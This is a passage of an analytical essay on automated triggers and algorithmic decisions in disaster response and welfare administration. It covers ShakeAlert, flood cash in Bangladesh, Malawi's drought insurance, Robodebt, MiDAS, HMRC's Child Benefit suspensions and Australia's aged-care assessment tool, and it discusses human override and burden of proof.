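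The USGS (2026) traced the alert to readings from five stations. A malfunction in communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centers produced false readings at three of the stations. The fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. Requiring several stations to agree protects well against independent errors. If three stations each had a one in 1,000 chance of a false reading at some moment, the chance of all three being wrong at once would be one in a billion. But if they share a communications link that fails one time in 1,000, all three can be wrong that often.

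In January 2026 the USGS called its safeguards "insufficient" and said it was working on changes to how the software recognizes false readings. In March its automated detection system reported several more earthquakes that had not happened, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). No loud phone alarms followed, as expected for estimated magnitudes of 3.2 to 3.8, which are below MyShake's threshold.

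When alerts go out without a person's decision, the work people do beforehand matters more, especially maintaining sensors and communications. Members of Congress asked the USGS about its alert criteria in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). Congress must also decide ShakeAlert's funding. KFI AM 640's *California Earthquake Alert System Faces Funding Cuts* (2026) reported in late November that the proposed 2027 budget would cut $25.2 million, while a House bill would keep the money.

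### Cash before a flood

Humanitarian aid usually arrives after a disaster, once agencies have appealed for money. Lydia Poole, of the Centre for Disaster Protection, writes that this can make aid late, inadequate and subject to politics. After severe floods in Bangladesh in 2019, cash from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund took 100 days to reach households. *Anticipatory action* is meant to avoid these problems by setting a forecast threshold, agreeing on a plan and arranging the money before a disaster.

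*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the fund's attempt to do better on Bangladesh's Jamuna River in 2020. The scheme had two triggers, the first of which required a ten-day forecast showing a more than 50% chance that the river's flow would exceed its one-in-five-year level for three days in a row. Forecasts met this condition on July 4. The first trigger released no cash, but the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, chose which areas to help and began phoning households to check their details. On July 11 the five-day forecast put the water more than 0.85 meters above the government's danger level. This met the second trigger and committed WFP to paying.

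WFP made the first payments on July 14, three days before the forecast peak at the main gauge. It paid more than half the households that day and made the last payments on July 30. On average, the money arrived seven days before the water peaked locally. Each of the 23,434 households received 4,500 taka (about $53, or two weeks' food), for a total of about $1.2 million. The Anticipation Hub calls it the fastest transfer in the fund's history.

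To move this fast, WFP hired a single mobile-money company, bKash. WFP had aimed to reach 40,000 households and spoke to 38,000 of them, but it could pay only those with a working bKash account. Pople and colleagues used households without one, from the same lists and villages, as a comparison group. They surveyed 9,038 households by phone 10 to 12 weeks later, and a smaller sample after five months. The right-hand column of the table shows the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect.

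| Outcome | No early cash | Early cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last result is the most impressive but among the less certain, because it depends on what people in the smaller sample remembered five months later. Households that got the cash also lost somewhat fewer assets, but they did not borrow significantly less. After five months, adults in these households were eating better than those in the comparison group, but the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared.

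The study was not randomized, and people with working accounts had slightly more schooling. Among respondents with no schooling, the effects on welfare were similar, but the effects on preparation and asset loss were no longer statistically significant. It is also unclear how much the money itself helped and how much it helped by acting as a warning, since only 60% of the comparison group recalled hearing a warning.

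The study mainly shows that poor families facing a flood do better with $53 than without it. It could not compare cash before the flood with the same amount soon after, which is the comparison a donor needs. The 2021 version, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, reported a small improvement from getting the money even one day earlier, but in the 2026 version that result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. Still, only help that arrives before a flood can help families move their animals in time, and families who received the early cash did so more often. If the flood had not come, the money would still have gone to poor people who spend most of it on food, so a false alarm would have wasted much less than a needless evacuation.

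### Malawi's missing drought

*Parametric insurance* also pays out automatically when an index, such as rainfall or a model's estimate of damage, crosses an agreed threshold, so nobody has to assess the actual losses first. African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, offers governments this kind of drought cover through an affiliated insurer.

Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season for $4.7 million. Reeves (2017) describes the terms in *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report for the charity ActionAid. The insurer's model used satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a reference crop had enough water, then how many people a shortfall would affect and how much it would cost to help them. If the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people would be affected and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million, Malawi would receive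 a share of the excess cost, up to $30 million.

The president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May a national committee that included UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The insurance model estimated 20,594, so no payout was due. The model also placed these people in the center of the country, while the committee found that the south was worst hit.

African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the rainfall data were sound and the model had worked as designed, but the model wrongly assumed that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Many had switched to a variety that takes 90 days, which has less chance to recover from a dry spell because it ripens before later rains can help. According to Reeves, local researchers found that this variety made up 60% of the maize planted. Correcting this one assumption raised the estimate from about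 20,000 people to two million, as a Malawian official explains in The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout*.

The insurer then issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million in mid-November. Malawi received the money in January 2017. It had planned to get any payout in May and start distributing food by August. Reeves reports that the whole drought response cost an estimated $395 million, so even a prompt payout of this size would have covered only about 2% of it.

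The corrected figure of two million people may still have been too low. The policy's two thresholds imply a cost of about $42 per person. At that rate, helping two million people would cost $84 million, about $26 million above the threshold, and Malawi got roughly a third of the excess. With the official count of 6.5 million, the same formula would have reached the $30 million cap. The two counts differ slightly in what they measure, though, because people may need food aid for reasons other than the latest drought. Reeves argues that the model should have included rising food prices and the damage left by earlier floods and droughts. The insurer rejected the report's findings, according to VOA.

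African Risk Capacity concluded that it must check countries' data more carefully. Reeves notes an interim explanation that the people setting up the model had concentrated on matching past droughts and overlooked current farming. GFDRR (2017), a technical note for the World Bank's disaster-risk program, tests how much changes in the model's inputs affect its results. An insurer could run such a test before selling a policy. If the crop assumption can change the result a hundredfold, the insurer would have good reason to survey what farmers are growing.

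Malawi did not renew its policy for the next season. It later bought cover again, and in August 2024 it received $11.2 million for another drought, according to the Associated Press' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* (2024).

### When the trigger and the event disagree

Insurers use the term *basis risk* for the chance that a payout does not match the loss it was meant to cover. The same idea applies to any automatic trigger:

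| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger met | Help when needed (Bangladesh, July 2020) | Unneeded action (ShakeAlert, December 2025) |
| Trigger not met | No help despite the need (Malawi, May 2016) | Nothing happens, and nothing should |

When an insurance policy fails to pay out after a disaster, the government is worse off than if it had not bought insurance, because it has also lost the premium. Averaging rainfall across regions can make such failures more likely. An earlier Malawian scheme used a national drought index and never paid out, because good rain in one region always offset drought in another. If half the country gets 40% of its normal rain and the other half gets 140%, the average is 90%, which looks like an ordinary year.

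Triggers remove much of the delay and bargaining of ordinary aid. Households in Bangladesh did not have to wait for a donor to decide that their flood was important enough to fund. But a trigger limits help to whatever its designers thought to measure. In Malawi, officials and UN agencies could see the hunger, but their evidence did not count under the contract. Bargaining may then return. Malawi's finance minister reportedly mentioned an agreed payment of $4 million in September 2016, and a senior official told Reeves that the government had taken its case to the insurer's board. The insurer, African Risk Capacity, denied that it had negotiated.

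The case for automatic action is strongest when delay is dangerous and a false alarm does little harm. A train stopped by a false alarm can start again, and a poor family can still use cash sent because of a wrong forecast. But if a false alarm automatically stops someone's benefits, they may be unable to pay the rent.

### Between automatic and discretionary

Two-stage triggers like the one in Bangladesh start cheap preparations after an early, uncertain forecast and release large sums only after a later, better one. If the second forecast had shown no flood, WFP would have lost little more than the cost of some phone calls. The time between the stages also helps in finding problems. WFP could have used it to sign up a second payment company for households without bKash accounts, if the plan had provided for one.

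Another design gives a named official a limited time, say six hours, to veto the action after the forecast crosses the threshold. If she does nothing, the action goes ahead. Under an ordinary approval rule, nothing happens while officials delay, which is how Valencia's phone alert could be held up through hours of discussion. A six-hour veto would have fit easily into the three days between Bangladesh's second trigger and the first payments. A veto is useless for earthquakes, where the closest equivalent is a second automatic check such as JR East's S-wave trigger.

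The rules should limit an official's veto to facts the trigger cannot take into account, such as a broken gauge. If she can also use the veto because the budget is tight, the scheme will bring back the political bargaining it was supposed to avoid. She may also rarely use it, since people would blame her if she stopped a payment and the flood came.

A veto can only prevent unneeded action, so a scheme also needs a reserve fund for disasters the model misses, and a rule for opening it. Reeves points out that African Risk Capacity had neither such a fund nor an agreed procedure for reviewing decisions. The German government, one of its main backers, opposed any precedent for negotiating payouts when a policy's conditions had not been met. That concern is reasonable, because a government that can negotiate a payout has a reason to exaggerate.

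The reserve could also open automatically. For example, if an independent count of people in need is more than three times the model's estimate, the fund would pay a fixed sum within 30 days and investigate afterward. In Malawi the official count was more than 300 times the model's estimate, so under this rule the country could have received some money in June 2016, while researchers were still finding out which maize its farmers had planted. Higher premiums or smaller ordinary payouts would have to fund the reserve. A cap on each payment would limit what a government could gain by inflating the count.

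## Letting an estimate settle a person's claim

When an agency acts on a mistaken estimate about someone's benefits, it may leave that person to correct the mistake. A tax office that suspects a family has moved abroad can write and ask where they live, or it can stop their payments and wait for them to prove that they never left. Stopping the payments first doesn't make the estimate any more certain, but it lets the estimate settle the claim unless the family disproves it.

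Moving the burden of proof to claimants also makes the estimate look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 claims, of which 400 are wrong, and ends every claim that the claimant can't prove. If a quarter of the 600 honest claimants miss the letter asking for proof or can't find the documents, the agency ends 150 valid claims along with the 400 wrong ones. It will then record 55% of the flagged claims as wrong, when only 40% were. If a longer form keeps half the honest claimants from proving their claims, the recorded share rises to 70%.

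### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people it had overpaid, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight. The tax office's income figures did not show this, so the department spread the income evenly over the period and compared the result with what she had reported. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), she then had to explain any difference. If she didn't, the department decided she owed it money.

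Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total. She earns nothing in the second half and claims benefits. Averaging spreads her income over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. Because she truthfully reported earning nothing in the last 13, she now seems to have hidden A$13,000.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no earnings, she is entitled to A$600. With earnings of A$1,000, she would be entitled to 600 − 0.5 × 900 = A$150. The department would claim that it overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

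In general, the scheme calculated the overpayment for each fortnight on benefits as

B(r) − B(Y/n)

where B(y) is the benefit due to someone with income y, r is the income she reported, Y is her total income for the period and n is the number of fortnights in it. The calculation is reliable only if she really earned about Y/n in that fortnight. That is roughly true of someone with a steady wage, but people with steady wages are less likely to go on and off benefits. A large gap was a reasonable ground for asking her about her earnings. To answer, she might need payslips from a job she had left.

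The law required the department to use her actual fortnightly income, and officials knew before the scheme began that this was a problem. The Federal Court quotes the findings of a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, on how they dealt with it. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change, but by March 3 the proposal for Cabinet said no change was needed. The proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued.

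The federal government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking tax refunds or money from their bank accounts. It stopped in November 2019, the same month some of them brought a class action.

In the first settlement, the government agreed to return the A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. It also promised not to pursue certain people for invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In its July 2023 report, the royal commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The commission also made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had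 never seen. The lawyers used them to allege that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared.

The government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved the settlement on June 23, 2026. There was no trial, so the court did not decide whether the allegation about the officials was true. If the government took more than a person owed, that person can receive A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them, and larger claims need more evidence. The refunds, interest and new compensation come to about A$1.34 billion. InDaily puts the two settlements at more than A$2 billion, but that figure seems to include debts that the government cancelled and had never collected.

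The commission blamed the automation for much of the harm and called the removal of "the human element" a key factor (quoted in Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). But people had noticed the legal problem before any software ran, and others left it out of the proposal.

### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The software compared what claimants said with other records, such as those of their employers, and treated unexplained mismatches as fraud. A mismatch may show that a payment was too high, but it doesn't show that anyone lied, because a claimant can misunderstand a form and an employer can enter the wrong date.

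Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the fraud finding was wrong in 93% of them. Boing Boing (2016) reports that the state had yet to audit about 30,000 others, so the 93% figure covers fewer than half of the flagged cases.

The state auditor had already found that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appealed cases are a poor sample because innocent people probably appeal more often than guilty ones. The later review is better evidence because it didn't depend on who had appealed. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so those who didn't know about them could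 not appeal in time.

The agency did not require a member of staff to read each case until shortly before a critical auditor's report in 2015, according to Boing Boing. The false accusations had brought in millions of dollars in fines, which went into a fund that the legislature later used to balance the state budget. Because the state profited from these mistakes, it had less reason to look for them.

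Claimants sued, arguing that the state had taken their money without due process. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages, and the state later settled.

### Child Benefit and the missing return flights

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent who claims for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child is 16, so payments to a family that emigrates can continue for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these families. The Home Office matched claimants to airline records and identified those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then suspended their payments and asked them for proof that they lived in Britain.

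The records were a weak basis for this. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data included people who had cancelled their trips. The match also covered only flights, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland who flew from Belfast and came back through Dublin had the same problem. The Home Office had told HMRC not to judge residence from the data alone.

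In a 2024 pilot, HMRC followed that advice. Experienced staff first checked the payroll records and dropped anyone who still seemed to have a job in Britain. These staff were not available in time for the full rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It thought the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. Working-level staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment.

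Other changes made it harder for families to clear themselves of suspicion. Those who had traveled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. The search also went back five years instead of one. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout began. Some families came under suspicion over an absence that ended before the child was born.

By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Thousands of them telephoned, and members of Parliament complained. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* says that its own articles and the Guardian's exposed the use of bookings that nobody had taken up. The Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, dates HMRC's discovery that dropping the payroll check had caused problems to the middle of that month. The National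 Audit Office compares the results as of April 2026 with those of the pilot:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The auditors' press release said that HMRC had suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants. This counts the 8,829 but leaves out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared after HMRC had stopped their payments. Together they make 14,156, or 59% of the total. In September, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave newer figures of about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible claimants.

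The exercise looked even worse in November 2025. Only 8% of the cases closed by then were ineligible, because HMRC could clear families quickly but took until January or February to decide most of the others. The Detail's count of more than 17,000 wrongly suspended families, made while the National Audit Office was starting its investigation, was too high.

Dropping the payroll check explains only part of the difference from the pilot. Excluding the 5,327 cases that the check eventually cleared, about 51% of the decided cases in the rollout were ineligible, compared with 61% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the remaining gap to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, once the complaints began. This may have let some ineligible families keep their payments. The pilot may also have cut off eligible families who couldn't produce the paperwork. HMRC ended payments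 to people who never replied, and its figures don't list them separately, so nobody can tell from these totals how many had really left the country.

HMRC backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It had forecast savings of £366 million over five years based on the pilot, but Marks now expects less than the £350 million the government announced in 2024.

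Since March 2026, HMRC has run the payroll check first and given claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments. It has added ferry and rail journeys to the data, shortened the forms and excluded people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. It began with 50 new enquiries a week. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases, and in almost half of them the claimant was ineligible.

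Giving a month's notice would have cost HMRC little the first time. A month of Child Benefit for two children is about £195 at 2026–27 rates, so paying it to each of the 9,300 ineligible claimants would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the estimated savings, even if HMRC recovered none of it. Most of the 14,400 eligible families could then have answered a letter without losing any income.

HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making and that staff suspended each payment by hand. There is no reason to doubt this. Having staff make the decisions did not protect these families, because they suspended payments before anyone had looked for evidence in the claimant's favor.

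### A discretion missing from the software

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalizes job seekers who miss appointments or don't apply for enough jobs. At the third penalty, the government cancels the person's benefit, and they lose four weeks' payments and have to reapply. The system's software used an official's answer to one question to settle a different one, rather than estimating anyone's income or place of residence.

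Until April 2022, an official who found that the job seeker had no reasonable excuse "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official could decide that cancellation was the wrong response, for example because someone who missed a morning appointment had turned up later that day. But nobody changed the software, which still canceled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials had not considered at all whether cancellation was the right response.

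The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) believed the new wording only described what it already did. Its policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the software worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new law meant. Outside lawyers noticed the mistake in September 2023 while advising on something else, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. DEWR had draft legal advice about the risk by March 2024, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, but didn't pause these cancellations until July.

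By then the system had made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 46% of these people were First Nations Australians, who made up 16% of those using the employment service. Some of the decisions would probably have been the same if an official had considered them properly. By December 2025, DEWR had repaid 604 people an average of about A$1,450 each. People who weren't offered compensation had to find old records to support a claim, which again put the burden of proof on the citizen. The Ombudsman called this requirement unfair because the agency had made the error.

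### Granting automatically but not refusing

Welfare agencies still have good reasons to automate. A computer can approve a claim in seconds, and the applicant may need the money for this month's rent. It treats like cases alike, which officials using discretion may not. Automation may also raise take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit, because an agency that already holds someone's records can pay them without requiring a form they might never fill in. HMRC did something similar to correct its own mistake. By mid-November 2025 it had automatically restored the 5,327 payments after a simplified payroll check, without waiting for those families to send in evidence.

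One proposed rule would keep these advantages and avoid most of the harm by letting a system grant a benefit automatically but allowing only a person to refuse one, stop one or demand money back. DEWR has moved in this direction. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR promises to consider each job seeker's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness, before it reduces or cancels a payment for missed obligations. According to The Point (2026), the government set aside A$44 million to repair the framework, largely to pay for human decision-makers. DEWR resumed two parts of the framework in October 2026 and, according to People Matters, expects to resume the remaining penalties in early 2027.

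The cost-loss rule for flood warnings gives some support to this asymmetry. Let G be the money lost by continuing to pay a wrong claim, and H the harm done by stopping a right one. Stopping the payment is the better choice only when the probability that the claim is wrong is above

H/(G + H)

If stopping a £200 payment in error does £800 of harm through missed rent and expensive borrowing, the threshold is 80%. In HMRC's first rollout, 39% of the flagged claims were wrong, even if everyone who failed to reply is counted as having a wrong claim. The formula could still allow automatic refusals based on an estimate that is nearly always right. Some refusals need no estimate, such as when a benefit ends on a child's 20th birthday and a computer can check the date as well as an official can.

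The rule would have stopped Robodebt and MiDAS, but it would have allowed HMRC's suspensions, because staff made them. It should therefore also require the agency to first establish the fact that makes the person ineligible. Officials could then use averaged income or missing return flights to decide whom to ask, but they would need other evidence to establish that fact. Claimants would still have to cooperate. An agency can't prove where someone lives if she ignores every letter, so it would need the power to suspend her payment after a warning and a reasonable time.

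Automatic grants can also harm recipients if the agency later wants the money back. During the pandemic, Michigan paid $39 billion in unemployment benefits to 3.5 million residents. Lawmakers of both parties had urged the agency to pay quickly, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). Bridge Michigan reports that a state audit found at least $3.9 billion of the payments were improper and that the state would probably never recover most of it. The auditor partly blamed the agency's leaders, whose actions had "directly contributed" to invalid processes, according to WDET's *Michigan Unemployment Agency Overpays $3.9 Billion in Improper Benefits, Audit Says*.

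In July 2021 the agency told about 700,000 people that it had to recheck their claims. Many had already spent the money, presumably on food and rent. Someone the agency refuses at the start can look for other help, but someone it pays by mistake may face an unexpected debt of thousands of dollars. In 2022 the agency gave up its claim to $555 million from 76,000 people, or about $7,300 each. Some 400,000 others received waivers for federal benefits, according to Bridge Michigan.

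So the asymmetry protects people only if it also covers the recovery of money already paid. An agency that grants benefits automatically should bear the cost of its own mistakes, and reclaim money only after an official has shown that the claimant gave false information or knew the payment was wrong. This would be expensive and would let some people keep money they had no right to. Thieves using stolen identities will also exploit any system that pays before it checks.

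An agency could limit these losses by copying the two-stage trigger that the World Food Programme used in Bangladesh. It would confirm the applicant's identity, pay the first month automatically, and check the rest of the claim before the second payment. If the check found a mistake, the applicant could owe at most one month's benefit.

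## Deciding whether officials may overrule the result

A rule that only a person may refuse a benefit protects nobody if that person must accept the software's answer. In Australia, for example, officials issue each decision about how much home care an older person receives, but since November 1, 2025, the law hasn't let them change the funding level calculated by software called the Integrated Assessment Tool.

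The money comes from Support at Home, a program that pays for help such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that people can stay out of nursing homes. Its eight levels are worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. If someone is placed one level too high or too low, their funding is wrong by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

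### How the tool sets a funding level

An assessor interviews the older person, which can take up to three hours if the person's needs are complex. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that about 24% of assessments take place by phone. The assessor enters answers about the person's physical, cognitive and social needs and, if the answers warrant it, adds one or more of 11 clinically validated tests. The tests in a 2023 trial included a mobility index, a depression scale and a cognitive test for Indigenous Australians.

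The algorithm then works in three layers, which staff describe in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). It identifies what the person can do, then how far existing help meets her needs, and then any "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than similar people's. The result puts her at one of the eight levels, in a separate home support program, or in neither. Another algorithm sets her priority, which affects how long she waits for the money. An official called an assessment delegate then issues the decision.

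Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, calls the algorithm "rules-based" in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, but it also contains a statistical estimate. An official explained in an October 2025 email that the government's published Rules spell out two of the layers but leave out the regression equations that produce the compounding factors. The weights in these equations come from data. The handwritten layers also estimate something nobody has measured, which is how much help a person needs.

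The designers had experts judge how much support people would need, based on their answers, so the proxy target is expert opinion. A better check would be to follow people for a year or two and see what care they used and how they fared, but the Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence of anyone doing this. It also argues that the errors of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. They may, but errors in separate tests can also cancel out.

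### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool in a small 2022 trial in which actors played the older people. The department then ran a three-month trial from April 2023, which produced 22,002 real assessments. Its consultants, Taylor Fry, mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. Their brief did not cover whether the tool could be used without a person making the final decision. They advised running such a system for a period with no direct effect on funding, and said their opinion relied partly on the department's freedom to leave the final decision to a person.

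They also found that under 3% of participants had taken the depression scale or either of two incontinence scales (fewer than about 660 records for each scale), probably because few people met the criteria for them.

Greg Pugh, a senior official at the department, told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove the override while preparing the 2024–25 budget. The department's papers from October 2025 show that it told assessors an updated manual would "clarify" when they could override the tool, and that they were not to use the function to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. In talking points for calls to assessment organizations, the department said that an assessor recommending ongoing home support must accept the tool's result.

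Calling this a clarification understated the change. One question in a list of questions and answers prepared for the same release begins, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asks how anyone will know that the algorithm gives the correct outcome. The suggested answer is that the algorithm uses data from over 22,000 assessments. Having many assessments makes an estimate more stable, but it can't show that the estimate is right. Another answer rules out an exception for First Nations people.

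The override button stayed in the software because assessors could still use it to recommend a nursing home or a short-term program, such as end-of-life care. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any improper overrides with the assessors' employers. This is the reverse of Australia's penalties for job seekers, where the law gave officials discretion that the software left out.

The department told assessors that it was following "clear legal guidance", since the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level. Under the Rules, an assessor can't change the level, but the government wrote them and still has to justify that restriction.

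### The case for a result nobody can change

Pugh's main reason was consistency. Under the old system, he said, people with similar needs received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved roughly 20–25% of home care packages at the highest of the four old levels, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

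The gap between 20–25% and 60% is hard to explain by need alone, and letting officials overrule the result freely could bring the gap back. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they can't find a provider.

However, an algorithm guarantees the same result only for the same answers. Two assessors may still record different answers for the same person, especially if one visits her at home and the other telephones. To test the new system's consistency, the department could have two assessors independently assess the same few hundred people and compare the resulting levels.

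Aged care minister Sam Rae has said that the system is also faster, with around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, according to Aged Care Insite. Speed mattered, because in October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, for an average of 53.5 days. But removing the override can't have saved much time. If assessors spent two hours on each of those 250,000 assessments, overrode 8% of them and took 15 minutes to explain each change, the explanations would add 5,000 hours to 500,000, or 1%.

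Cost is a better argument against overrides. If overrides moved 20,000 people up one level, at A$10,000 each, they would cost A$200 million a year. With a fixed budget, that money would come from people still waiting. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on June 30, 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An assessor doesn't see the people her decision would delay. But the budget may not have been the constraint recently. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of Parliament, said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year.

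Assessors told Aged Care Insite that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgment (*Integrated Assessment Tool*, 2026). They can write what they notice in free-text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use those fields. At the inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, another department official, answered that delegates check that assessors have filled in the tool properly, and that free text helps the assessor write a support plan. Both are useful, but neither helps someone who gets the wrong level despite accurate answers.

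Lynda Henderson, who helped design the system, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared it to Robodebt, according to Aged Care Guide. Unlike Robodebt, which broke the law, this system operates under a law that requires officials to accept its result.

### The Ombudsman's report and the Senate's response

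Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, published a 104-page report on the system on October 26, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The public could not learn how an assessor's answers produced a result, and he called the tool a "technological black box". The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, about explaining automated decisions and having a body to audit them.

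The official who wrote about the regression equations in 2025 had said that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, because a formula that experts could easily check is still opaque to people who have never seen it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on October 6. Anderson welcomed this but said it was unclear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a result.

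The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also said the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

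Anderson reported complaints, including one about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. He did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) rightly notes that one case like hers is not a statistical evaluation.

The review figures don't settle the matter either. By the time of the hearing with Pugh and Atkinson, about 800 people had asked the department to review a decision. It had finished 181 reviews and changed 24 decisions (13%). Later figures in Aged Care Guide list 92 decisions affirmed and 132 varied or set aside, so 59% of the decided cases had changed. Another 215 requests were withdrawn, and 102 had no legal standing. Like the fraud appeals in Michigan, these cases are a poor sample, so neither percentage is an error rate for the tool.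 Reviewers presumably have to follow the same Rules as assessors. If so, they can correct a wrong answer in the assessment but not a wrong formula.

Anderson recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The Senate had already passed a similar bill against the votes of the governing Labor party, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). The bill, introduced by Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, would let assessors vary a result that their clinical judgment suggests is inaccurate. HelloCare (2026) reports that it would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. Aged Care Insite reports that the bill stalled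 after the Senate vote and that Labor moved to shut down debate.

In late November a Senate committee joined the calls for an override. According to Head Topics, its interim report makes 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to permit human intervention at the point of assessment. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, writes that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. Flawed scoring can delay care for individuals, but a wrong priority that makes one person wait longer usually lets someone else get care sooner, and the total wait depends mostly on how many places the government funds.

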